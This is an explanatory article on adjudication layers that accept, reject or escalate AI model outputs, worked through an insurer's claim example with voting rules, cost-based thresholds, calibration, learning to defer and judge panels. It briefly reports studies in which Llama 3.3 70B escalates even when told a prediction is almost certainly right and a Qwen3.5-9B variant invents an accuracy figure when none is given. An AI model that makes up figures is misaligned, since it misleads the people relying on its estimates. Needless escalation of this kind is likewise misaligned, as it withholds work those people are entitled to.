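# Adjudication layers: how automated systems accept, reject or escalate model outputs

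## What an adjudication layer does

An adjudication layer, or gate, is the component of an automated system that accepts, rejects or escalates the outputs of AI models. Escalating a case means withholding an automatic decision and passing the case to a stronger checker, usually a person. Each output that reaches the gate is a candidate output, which is an answer, decision or proposed action that one run of a model has produced and nobody has yet acted on. Insurers, scientific publishers and makers of software agents all use gates.

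The running example is an insurer that runs a language model three times on every claim. On one claim, two runs return "pay" and the third returns "deny". The insurer needs a rule to decide whether to pay, refuse or send the claim to a claims handler. Insurers already use "adjudication" to mean deciding a claim, but here it means deciding what to do with a model's output. The difference matters because accepting the output "deny" means the customer gets no money, while rejecting that output leaves the claim open.

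The insurer has good reason to check the model's output before acting on it. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark from Fudan and Nanjing universities, tested six language models on 3,780 claim files. The models correctly decided whether to pay in 74 to 80% of cases. Four human claims experts averaged 97% on a sample of about a tenth of the files. A language model wrote the files, and real ones have more gaps and contradictions, so the percentages would not be exactly the same for an insurer's own claims.

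### A claim's path through the gate

To produce the candidate outputs, each run reads the same claim file and returns its verdict without access to the others. A run may crash or return text that no program can read. Agno's *Quality review pipeline*, a sample program from a toolkit for building AI agents, has two models extract contact details from a text and stops if either model fails to return a valid result. Treating a missing answer as agreement instead would lead the insurer to mistake two "pay" verdicts and one crash for a unanimous vote.

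The layer then compares the outputs, and whether two runs agree depends on what the insurer chose to compare. If both return "pay" but one puts the amount at $400 and the other at $900, they agree on the decision but not on the amount. When *InsClaimBench* required the right amount as well as the right decision, the models' accuracy fell to between 48 and 73%. Agno's program uses another model to make the comparison, with instructions to flag a field only if both extractors found a value and the values differ. If only one finds a phone number, the program continues as though they agreed, unless a developer changes the instruction.

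The gate then needs a confidence estimate, a number for how far to trust the output. Two votes out of three give 0.67. The insurer could also ask the model to state its own confidence, or have a judge (a model that assesses another model's output) score the verdict. None of these numbers can be treated as the probability that the verdict is right until someone has checked it against claims with known answers. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual correctness, and a vote share can be badly calibrated because all three runs can make the same mistake.

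The decision rule turns the estimate into an outcome. If the insurer follows the majority, it pays the disputed claim; if it demands unanimity, the claim goes to a handler. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which describes a system for labelling historical documents, favours strict agreement between two models over a majority of three, which lets fewer errors through unnoticed but gives people more cases to review. A rule may also treat some verdicts differently from others. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) found that agreement between two models on patients' online messages was reliable when both chose "self-care" and unreliable when both chose "urgent clinician review". A rule that accepted every agreement would therefore accept unreliable verdicts on messages marked urgent.

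The system then acts on the output or escalates it to another model or a person. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three models from different companies classify each case independently, and a fourth, the adjudicator, decides any case where their labels differ. In *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, Wu and Hsieh (2026) describe a system at the travel company Trip.com in which three models vote on which experiment to try next and whether to keep a change to the code. When the models disagree, a human scientist reads each model's short rationale and chooses. The team uses the vote only for those two decisions because it triples the cost and they saw no benefit on routine work that would justify it.

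Finally, the layer records the outputs, the estimate, the rule in force and the outcome. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how this works in Project Nemo, the insurer's Australian system for claims over spoiled food. Six AI agents handle planning, security, policy coverage, weather, fraud and the payout amount, and a seventh summarizes their decisions on each claim for the employee who decides on payment. The record has to include accepted cases too, because an insurer that files only disputed cases won't find the claims it paid by mistake.

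### Why repeated runs differ

The simplest reason is random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A single different word early in the reasoning can change the verdict.

Developers can set the "temperature", which governs this randomness, to zero so that the software always takes the most probable token, but on ordinary servers the output can still differ between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New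 York City". The responses differed because a server handles requests in batches whose size depends on other users' traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits of the result, and those digits determine which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Fixing the order of addition made all 1,000 texts identical.

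How often a rerun changes the verdict, and not just the wording, varies widely. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), judge models compared the same pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall, and about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% on one of the same benchmarks. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of outcomes on single prompts changed in a rerun that altered nothing. The insurer therefore has to measure its own model on its own claims.

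Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models whether an automated checker could verify a given condition, then rephrased the question without changing its meaning. Claude Opus contradicted its earlier label on 33% of borderline conditions and 5% of clear ones; for GPT-4o the figures were 44% and 7%. Because the labels change more often on borderline conditions, disagreement between them is a useful reason to escalate a case to a person.

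Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly when all three runs come from one model. Repeated runs show where a model's answers vary, but if it confidently misreads an exclusion clause, all three runs will probably make the same mistake. An insurer can instead run three different models with different strengths. In *InsClaimBench*, Kimi K2.6 scored 87% on car claims and 78% on property claims, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 76% and 84%.

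### Counting the gate's errors

Suppose the insurer checks the gate on 1,000 claims, with one output each, and experts later determine that 900 outputs were right and 100 were wrong. A rejected output here is one the system discards without asking anybody, for instance because the payout exceeds the policy's limit.

| Gate's decision | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 784 | 16 | 800 |
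| Reject | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Escalate | 106 | 44 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The 16 wrong outputs in the top row are false accepts, wrong or harmful outputs that the gate let through. The 10 right outputs in the second row are false rejects, correct or harmless outputs that the gate stopped. Some authors call a false accept a "false positive" and others a "false negative", depending on whether they treat the gate as a detector of good outputs or of bad ones.

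Three figures describe the gate's performance, and each divides by something different:

- Coverage, the share of all cases decided without a person, is (800 + 50) / 1,000 = 85%.
- The accepted-error rate, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, is 16 / 800 = 2%.
- The share of all wrong outputs that got through is 16 / 100 = 16%.

People easily confuse the 2% with the 16% because the same 16 claims produce both. The insurer's accountants can use the accepted-error rate of 2% to estimate how many automatic decisions will be wrong, but it doesn't measure how well the gate stops errors. If a model is wrong 2% of the time and its gate accepts everything, the accepted-error rate is also 2%, even though every error gets through. Reading "2%" as "the gate catches 98% of mistakes" would be wrong for both systems.

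The accepted-error rate can also change when the gate does not. If a storm brings in harder claims, for example, the model might get 200 of 1,000 wrong. If the gate still passes 16% of wrong outputs and the same share of right ones as before, it accepts roughly 729 outputs, of which 32 are wrong. The accepted-error rate more than doubles, to 4.4%.

Neither figure covers the 150 escalated cases. If the claims handlers correct all 44 errors among them, the 16 false accepts are the only wrong outputs the insurer acts on. If the handlers approve all 150, the insurer acts on 60 wrong outputs out of 950, or 6.3%.

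Selective prediction is a simpler version of this problem, in which a system either answers or abstains. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A model *f* produces an answer *f(x)* for case *x*, and a selector *g* returns 1 to answer and 0 to abstain. Coverage is the probability that *g(x)* = 1. Selective risk is the expected loss given that *g(x)* = 1, which equals the accepted-error rate if a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. Because selective prediction has no automatic rejection, its coverage for the table would be 80%, not 85%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the field to the "reject option" that Chow analysed in 1970. In that term, "reject" means to decline to answer, which is closer to escalating a case than to discarding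 an output.

A selector can make fewer errors by answering fewer cases, so a coverage figure means little on its own. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. This coverage figure doesn't show how many of those decisions were wrong. Project Nemo uses seven agents but has zero coverage by the definition used here, because a person makes every payment decision. It still cut the handling time for small food claims from days to hours.

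### Answers, actions and the moment of the check

Some gates control answers, such as a label, a summary or a verdict in a claim file. Others control actions, such as transferring money, deleting a file or sending an email. Which kind a gate is depends on what happens to the output next. A gate on a "pay" verdict controls an answer if the verdict waits in a file for an employee. If the file is later connected to software that transfers the money immediately, the same gate, unchanged, controls the payment.

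When the output is an action, the timing of the check matters a great deal. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes systems that pause for confirmation before each consequential step, and others that let the agent act and show a person the results afterwards. Many let the agent run freely but halt it at specific danger signs, such as an irreversible operation. A later check can recover a mistaken payment or reveal that the gate has been making errors, but it cannot prevent the payment. Log entries marked "reviewed" tend to look much the same whether the check came before or after the action, so *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) proposes labeling every logged approval to show whether the check could have stopped the action or only observed it.

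Agents commonly pause to ask a person for approval before acting. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found such requests in 15 production systems. Frequent requests can cause approval fatigue, where people pay less attention because they must approve many mostly harmless actions.

### Two gates that send disagreement to people

The publisher Elsevier uses an adjudication layer to evaluate how well AI search tools answer scientific questions. In early 2024, a comparison of four models took 45 experts four weeks. *LLMs as a Jury* (Roche, 2025) describes the replacement, in which GPT-4 and Gemma2 each rate a response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance and other factors. If the two agree, the rating stands. If they disagree, or the question is complex, a person decides. Elsevier reports that this cut its experts' workload on search evaluations by more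 than 80%. That figure measures saved labour, which is close to coverage, the share of cases settled without a person. It would be the same if the two models often agreed on bad ratings. People also spot-check the cases where the models agree, which could catch such errors.

Mozilla.ai's code review tool, introduced in *The Star Chamber* (2026), sends a programmer's code to several models at once, by default Claude, GPT and Gemini. It groups their complaints by whether all the models, at least two or only one raised them. The programmer sees all three groups and decides what to fix. Separate automatic checks, not the review tool, block code that breaks rules with a yes-or-no answer, such as never storing passwords in the code. The tool's developer reports that complaints raised by all the models are almost always worth fixing, but that the most valuable remark sometimes comes from a single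 model and would be lost in a simple majority vote.

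## Choosing between accept, reject and escalate by cost

The insurer can work out its gate's thresholds from three costs. Suppose the model returns "pay" on a claim. If the gate accepts a wrong verdict, the insurer loses $100. If the gate rejects a correct one, the insurer spends $20 handling the complaint and reopening the claim. A review by a claims handler costs $5, and we assume for now that the handler never makes a mistake. Accepting a correct verdict or rejecting a wrong one costs nothing.

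Let *p* be the probability that the output is right. The expected cost of a choice is its average cost over many claims with the same *p*. Accepting costs 100(1 − *p*), rejecting costs 20*p*, and escalating costs 5 whatever *p* is.

| *p* | Accept | Reject | Escalate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $90 | $2 | $5 | Reject |
| 0.50 | $50 | $10 | $5 | Escalate |
| 0.90 | $10 | $18 | $5 | Escalate |
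| 0.98 | $2 | $19.60 | $5 | Accept |

Accepting has a lower expected cost than escalating when 100(1 − *p*) is less than 5, so the gate should accept above *p* = 0.95. Rejecting has a lower expected cost than escalating when 20*p* is less than 5, so the gate should reject below *p* = 0.25. It should escalate everything in between to a handler. Accepting requires more certainty than rejecting because a false accept costs five times as much as a false reject.

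The same steps give a general rule for other costs. If a false accept costs *A*, a false reject *R* and a review *V*, the gate accepts above 1 − *V*/*A* and rejects below *V*/*R*. A more expensive review moves both thresholds inwards, and they meet when *V* = *AR*/(*A* + *R*), which for the insurer is 2,000/120, or about $16.70. If a review costs more than that, the insurer's gate should accept above 0.83, reject below it and escalate nothing.

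Many systems cannot reject an output on their own and can only act or escalate. For these systems, *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that 1 − *V*/*A* is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost, provided *p*, the estimated probability of being right, is accurate. If an error costs four times as much as a review (*A* = 4*V*), the system should act when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

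Estimating the costs in the formula takes some guesswork. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates them for content moderation, where a model decides whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. It prices a review at the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly wage, and an error at the future revenue lost when customers leave over undetected mistakes. A review came to about 64% of the cost of an error. At that ratio, the threshold drops to 0.36, and a review is worth paying for only if the model is probably wrong.

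### When the probability is wrong

These decisions depend on *p*, and a biased estimate shifts the effective thresholds without anybody noticing. If the insurer's model overstates its chance of being right by 0.10, a gate set to accept at 0.95 accepts claims whose true chance is 0.85. Accepting such a claim costs $15 on average, while reviewing it costs $5. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction, since an underconfident model wastes money on reviews.

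The estimate doesn't have to be exact, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether *p* is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96.

Bachar and colleagues' results show how much the quality of the estimate matters. They tested GPT-4o-mini on moderation decisions that included 150 errors. Trusting the model every time cost $127. Escalating whenever the model gave its chosen label a low probability cost $138, because it sent 339 decisions to reviewers. A second model, trained to predict errors from several signals, escalated 148 decisions and reduced the reported cost to $38.

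Both escalation figures are too low because the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It leaves out the cost of the error and then subtracts that cost as a saving. The $127 for 150 errors implies about 85 cents per error and 54 cents per review. If each saving is counted once, the published figures give roughly $224 for the simple signal and $122 for the trained one. Escalating with the trained signal is then only slightly cheaper than having no reviewers, while escalating with the simple signal is much more expensive.

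Some developers skip the formula and let the model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions about hotel bookings, loans, abusive comments and film recommendations. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical predictor was on that kind of case, then asked whether it would act on its own prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting when the stated accuracy reached about 53%. Llama 3.3 70B had a fitted switching point above 100%, so the model tended to escalate even when told the prediction was almost certainly right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its switching point.

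Some models chose better when told that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. GPT-5-mini chose the lower-cost option in 65% of cases at first and in 87% when it had the costs and more time to reason. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to write out the cost calculation was right almost every time when its instructions gave the accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up, usually between 75 and 85%, and chose correctly in only 48 to 68% of cases at the four-to-one cost ratio. Getting a reliable *p* is the hard part. The cost comparison takes one line of ordinary code, so there is little reason to leave it to a language model.

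### When the reviewer makes mistakes

So far the handler has been perfect. Now suppose the handler catches a share *c* of the wrong outputs and mistakenly stops a share *f* of the right ones. Escalating costs $5 for the review, plus the wrong outputs that the handler approves, plus the right ones that the handler stops:

5 + 100(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) + 20*fp*

If a handler catches one wrong output in seven and never stops a right one, the cost of escalating becomes 5 + 85.7(1 − *p*). Escalating then costs less than accepting only if *p* is below 0.65, and less than rejecting only if *p* is above 0.86. No claim meets both conditions, so escalation never has the lowest cost.

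| Handler | Reject | Escalate | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| Catches 80% of wrong outputs, stops 5% of right ones | below 0.64 | 0.64 to 0.93 | above 0.93 |
| Catches one wrong output in seven, stops no right ones | below 0.83 | never | above 0.83 |

A quick way to test whether a handler is worth having is to calculate the saving at *p* = 0.83, where escalation helps most and accepting and rejecting both cost $16.67. A review there saves (*c* − *f*) × $16.67 before the handler's own cost. For the one-in-seven handler that is $2.38, less than half the $5 price of the review. A review is worth $5 only if *c* − *f* is more than 0.3. A handler who approves everything or stops everything has a *c* − *f* of zero.

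In the earlier count of 1,000 claims, the gate escalated 150, of which the model had 106 right and 44 wrong. A perfect handler would settle them for $750. The one-in-seven handler would miss about 38 of the errors, for a total of about $4,520. Accepting all 150 without review would cost $4,400 and rejecting them all would cost $2,120, so either would cost the insurer less than using the one-in-seven handler.

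The value of escalation therefore depends on how accurately handlers review outputs, which the insurer has to measure on its own claims, so a system designer can't treat sending an output to a person as the safe default. The formula undervalues handlers who also correct the payout or notice a missing document, because it covers only approving or stopping an output.

The reviewer may also be a stronger model that answers the question from scratch. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) shows that the weaker model should then hand over a finished answer when *p* is below *q* − *V*/*A*, where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right. With the insurer's costs and a stronger model that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.85 instead of 0.95. The formula uses the same *q* for every case, but cases that are hard for a weak model are often hard for a strong one too. The formula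 then overstates the benefit of handing them over.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule is older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. In Chow's rule, an error costs 1 and declining costs *c*, and the system answers only if its most probable answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. With two possible answers, the system says "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − *c*, says "no" if it is below *c*, and declines in between. This is the insurer's rule with the same cost for both kinds of error.

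Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) recounts later work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are very inaccurate. They proposed separate thresholds for different classes. The insurer might do the same for "pay" and "deny", since wrongly refusing a customer and wrongly paying one have different costs anyway.

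The rule also applies the same penalty to every case it hands over, which assumes that whoever takes the cases does equally well on all of them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops that assumption and calls the result learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on the unpigmented kind. Chow's rule would pass those patients to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting unpigmented melanoma, the model should make the diagnosis even though it is unreliable. The paper proves that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the expert's expected loss is the same for every input.

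Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all errors carry the same penalty and asking the expert carries none, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. Under this rule, a model that is 60% likely to be right should keep a case the expert would get right 55% of the time, while a model that is 90% likely to be right should defer on a case the expert would get right 97% of the time.

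One method trains the model and the deferral rule together by adding "defer" as an extra label. Training rewards the correct label on every example, and also rewards "defer" on each example the expert got right. A model with limited capacity can then use less of it on cases the expert handles well and more on the rest. In 200 simulated tasks, a version that gave no reward for labelling cases the expert got right was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the model alone and comparing its confidence with the expert's. On an image-recognition task with 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70% accuracy, against 62% for the separate approach.

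A more accurate system can cost more to run. In another test, on images that crowdworkers had labelled, the joint system was right 96.3% of the time and the separate one 95.1%. But the joint system sent 48% of images to the human, and the separate one sent 21%. At $100 an error and $5 a review, the joint system would cost about $6.13 an image and the separate one $5.94. Mozannar and Sontag didn't include the cost of review in training for this test, and doing so would probably have made the joint system send fewer images to the human.

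A deferral rule can also treat people unequally even if the expert is fair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert. It rose to 0.45 when the system decided whether to defer by comparing the model's confidence with the expert's. The insurer would therefore have to check the combined system as well as its parts.

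Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that a jointly trained model is weakest on the cases it expects to defer, which it must decide itself if the claims handlers are off sick. Many methods for teams of experts also need every expert's opinion on every training case, which few companies have. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), later researchers showed that Mozannar and Sontag's training method can miss a perfect pairing of model and deferral rule even when one is available. Separate training is often the only option for an insurer that buys its language model from another company, because it can't retrain the model but can estimate how often each handler is right and set the gate accordingly.

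### When reviewers can take only so many cases

Under the cost rule, each additional review costs $5, however many claims the gate has already escalated. But handlers can review only a limited number of claims a day. Once they are fully booked, reviewing one claim means not reviewing another, so the cost of the review also includes the loss from leaving that other claim unreviewed.

If the handlers, again assumed to be perfect, can review only some of the claims between 0.25 and 0.95, the insurer should rank those claims by how much a review would save. At *p* = 0.83, a review saves $11.67 after its own cost. At 0.50 it saves only $5, because the gate could reject the claim at an expected cost of $10. A queue that puts the least confident outputs first would therefore choose the 0.50 claim over the 0.83 claim and save less. If the review slots run out at claims that save $5, the effective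 price of a review is $10, and the thresholds become 0.50 and 0.90 instead of 0.25 and 0.95. With fewer slots, the range of claims sent for review narrows further around 0.83.

Chow's analysis contains the same idea. If a system sends its most doubtful cases to people first, each further case is less likely to be an error, so the benefit of extra review shrinks. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve relating errors to declined cases equals the rejection threshold. A company that fixes the number of reviews has in effect also chosen a threshold, even if nobody has calculated it.

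A limit that applies to the whole team makes it harder to decide claims one at a time. If one handler is the best at every type of claim, a rule that picks the best reviewer for each claim sends them all to that handler. Alves and colleagues instead collect a batch of cases, estimate each reviewer's chance of being right on each one, and use an optimization program to assign the whole batch without exceeding anyone's limit. On simulated bank-fraud alerts, with nine simulated analysts, this cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The test did not measure whether real analysts' mistakes are as predictable.

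The burden of a review can also change during the day. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the delay that each new case causes to later ones, and show that the best threshold falls as the backlog grows, so an answer worth reviewing when the reviewers are idle may not be worth reviewing when they are busy. They assume that reviewers never make mistakes, but real reviewers do, and they make more when tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the reviewer's accuracy vary with the number of cases already handled, and keeps the workload between a lower and an upper limit.

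When the number of reviews is fixed, the order in which cases are reviewed can matter as much as that number. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested this on 136 patients whose courses of treatment a model had tried to reconstruct. Clinicians checked seven patients at a time until the remaining error fell to 5%. This took about 112 patients in random order, 84 when clinicians started with those for whom the model's reported confidence was lowest, and 63 with the study's own ranking method.

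A review queue should rank answers by more than their chance of being wrong, because a reviewer can't fix every error. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate an answer's review value by multiplying its chance of being wrong by how easily a reviewer could repair it and how much harm it would do, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Whether they ranked by risk alone or by review value, nearly all of the 144 answers selected were wrong. But about 102 of the errors selected by review value were repairable with the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk alone.

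However, review-value ranking favoured wrong numbers, which a reviewer can correct from a table, and in one run it left every overstated conclusion of a certain kind unread. When errors were weighted by severity, more harm remained than under the simpler ranking. The researchers had also planted the errors and assigned each type its severity and ease of repair. An insurer that copied the method would need to decide whether errors that are hard to fix are still worth catching. They often would be, because a handler who can't work out the right payout can still stop the wrong one.

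Reviewers also add little where experts disagree among themselves. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates uncertainty that more expert labels can reduce from uncertainty due to real disagreement between experts, which more labels can't reduce. On 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, sending experts the cases with high reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than sending those with the highest total uncertainty. However, choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels worked about as well as targeting reducible uncertainty.

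### When costs differ or have no common scale

A false accept on a $4,000 claim does more damage than one on a $40 claim. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining depends on the case. The insurer can instead vary the cost of a false accept by replacing the fixed $100 with the payout. With a perfect handler and the other costs unchanged, the gate should accept a $40 claim above *p* = 0.875 and a $4,000 claim only above 0.99875. A $5 review is never worth it for a payout under about $6.67.

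Few models can give a trustworthy probability of 0.99875, so in practice the insurer would send every large claim to a handler. Customers who learn that nobody checks small claims may start submitting more false ones. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats each claim separately.

The insurer can act even if it is unsure of a cost. Suppose a false accept costs somewhere between $50 and $200. The acceptance threshold then lies between 0.90 and 0.975, and the rejection threshold stays at 0.25. The exact cost affects only the claims that score between 0.90 and 0.975. If there are few of them, the insurer can review them all without settling on a figure.

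Some costs are hard to compare, such as handlers' time and the harm of wrongly refusing to pay for someone's medical treatment. Instead of weighing them against each other, a designer can limit one and minimize the other. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a model of this kind by Pietraszek, which minimizes the cost of errors while keeping the share of declined cases below a chosen level. An insurer could also cap the share of valid claims it refuses, then look for the gate that needs the fewest reviews. Checking that a gate stays under the cap is a separate statistical problem.

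Setting a limit on one kind of error implies a judgment about how bad it is compared with the other kind, even if nobody states that judgment. The fraud data that Alves and colleagues used came with the goal of catching as much fraud as possible while wrongly refusing no more than 5% of honest applicants. They calculated that this goal treats missing one fraud as being as bad as wrongly refusing about 17.5 customers. Whoever sets a limit can do the same calculation and ask whether they would defend that ratio to one of the wrongly refused customers.

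## Combining several outputs into one verdict

An insurer can use several models on one claim in two ways. Three runs can each decide the claim from scratch, and the gate then compares their verdicts. Or one run can decide the claim and a panel of several judges can assess that decision, with a stated rule for combining their votes.

### Counting repeated answers

The simplest rule takes the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, applied this plurality vote to repeated runs of one model. They sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and counted only the final answers. On a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The models they tested are long out of date, but developers still use the rule.

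Voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote. If three runs out of ten give a payout of $400 and the other seven give seven different amounts, $400 wins. A choice between "pay" and "deny" lacks this advantage because all the wrong verdicts are the same. If three independent runs are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Runs of one model share many of their mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. With voting, PaLM gained 17.9 points on a set of maths problems but 6.3 on a set of yes-or-no questions, though the two sets differ in other ways.

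A plurality vote always produces a winner, so on its own it never rejects or escalates a case. It therefore makes no false rejects, but every wrong winner is a false accept. To escalate some cases, the insurer has to require the winner to receive a minimum share of the votes, such as three out of three.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions to which the model assigned a higher probability. Accuracy on the maths problems was 74.1%, against 74.4% for a plain count, because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong.

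### When two answers count as the same

A program has to identify matching answers before it can count votes. Wang and colleagues had the model end each solution with "The answer is", then extracted the number that followed. The insurer can do much the same by having the model fill in fields for the verdict and the amount on each run, then converting "$400" and "400.00 USD" to one format.

Free text is harder to combine. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' programs. The judges did not keep to the labels they were given, so the researchers converted variants such as "incorrect" to "invalid". They also used fuzzy matching, which counts how many characters differ between two texts, to identify which piece of feedback a judge was discussing. This is a reasonable way to find a slightly misquoted sentence but a poor test of meaning,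 since "The loss is covered" and "The loss is not covered" differ by only four characters, counting the space.

If the outputs are programs, the gate can compare what they do, since two programs can return the same results with hardly a line in common. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, generated large numbers of programs and grouped them by behaviour. Programs that agree on every input tried may still differ on the next one.

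Sometimes a model has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. *Grading the Unannotated* (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026) used a model for this in a contest on matching job adverts to skills from ESCO, a European catalogue of 13,939 skills. Among other things, the model judged whether a proposed skill was equivalent to one a person had already chosen. It treated "use CAD software" as equivalent to "use CADD software", where the extra D stands for drafting. The model was given each skill's description as well as its name, which proved necessary. For example, ESCO defines "guide staff", which sounds like general management, as leading a team and keeping it informed about the rules on grants.

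A stricter test for explanations is whether each text implies the other. "The policy had lapsed" and "the policy lapsed in March because the customer stopped paying" fail this test because the first doesn't imply the second. The insurer has to decide whether that difference matters. It may not matter for the payment, but it does for the letter to the customer.

A tolerance can also make the groups inconsistent. If amounts within $10 of each other count as equal, $400 matches $410 and $410 matches $420, but $400 doesn't match $420. A program that adds each answer to the first group it fits may report a different majority depending on the order of the runs. Comparing every pair avoids this. In general, a loose definition of "same" causes false accepts by treating different answers as agreement, while a strict one sends the handlers claims on which the models agreed.

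### Majority, unanimity and veto

Suppose one run has decided a claim and three judges vote on whether the decision is correct. Each judge passes 95% of correct decisions and 30% of wrong ones, and we assume for now that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for accepting | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 95.0% | 30.0% | 0.65 |
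| At least one of three approves | over 99.9% | 65.7% | 0.34 |
| At least two of three approve | 99.3% | 21.6% | 0.78 |
| All three approve | 85.7% | 2.7% | 0.83 |

Youden's J is the share of right outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that accepts everything or tosses a coin scores 0. J equals *c* − *f* for the claims handler. Unlike J, plain accuracy gives a high score to a judge that accepts everything when most outputs are right.

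But J weights the two kinds of error equally, so the rule with the highest J isn't always the cheapest. Suppose 1,000 claims produce 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, with the earlier costs of $100 for a false accept, $20 for a false reject and $5 for a review by a perfect handler. If the gate escalates the outputs the judges stop, unanimity costs about $1,400 and a majority about $2,580. Unanimity needs 226 reviews instead of 85, but it lets through about 3 wrong outputs instead of 22. If the gate discards those outputs instead, unanimity becomes the more expensive rule, at about $2,840 against $2,290 for a majority, because it rejects 128 right outputs that nobody reviews. A strict rule is therefore a good choice mainly when somebody reviews what it stops.

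A veto rule rejects an output once a set number of judges object, which makes it stricter than a majority vote but more lenient than requiring unanimous approval. Jain and colleagues needed one because their judges approved almost everything. Most of the 14 models passed more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A simple majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while a rule that rejected feedback after four objections caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback.

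That is an improvement, but the panel still accepted more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback, and its J was only 0.26. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback and passed 83.8% of the valid feedback, which gives a J of 0.37. It separated valid from invalid feedback better than the 14-model panel did, but it also rejected more valid feedback. The number four was also chosen using human labels. An insurer that wants a veto rule therefore has to label some claims first, and may then find that one of its judges is better than the panel.

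### The unanimous-jury experiment

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested unanimity more thoroughly, on database queries. They wrote 82 plain-English requests about an online shop's data, from simple lists to nested calculations, and had 15 open models turn each into a query. They ran each query on ten copies of the database, each containing different data, and counted it as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on all ten.

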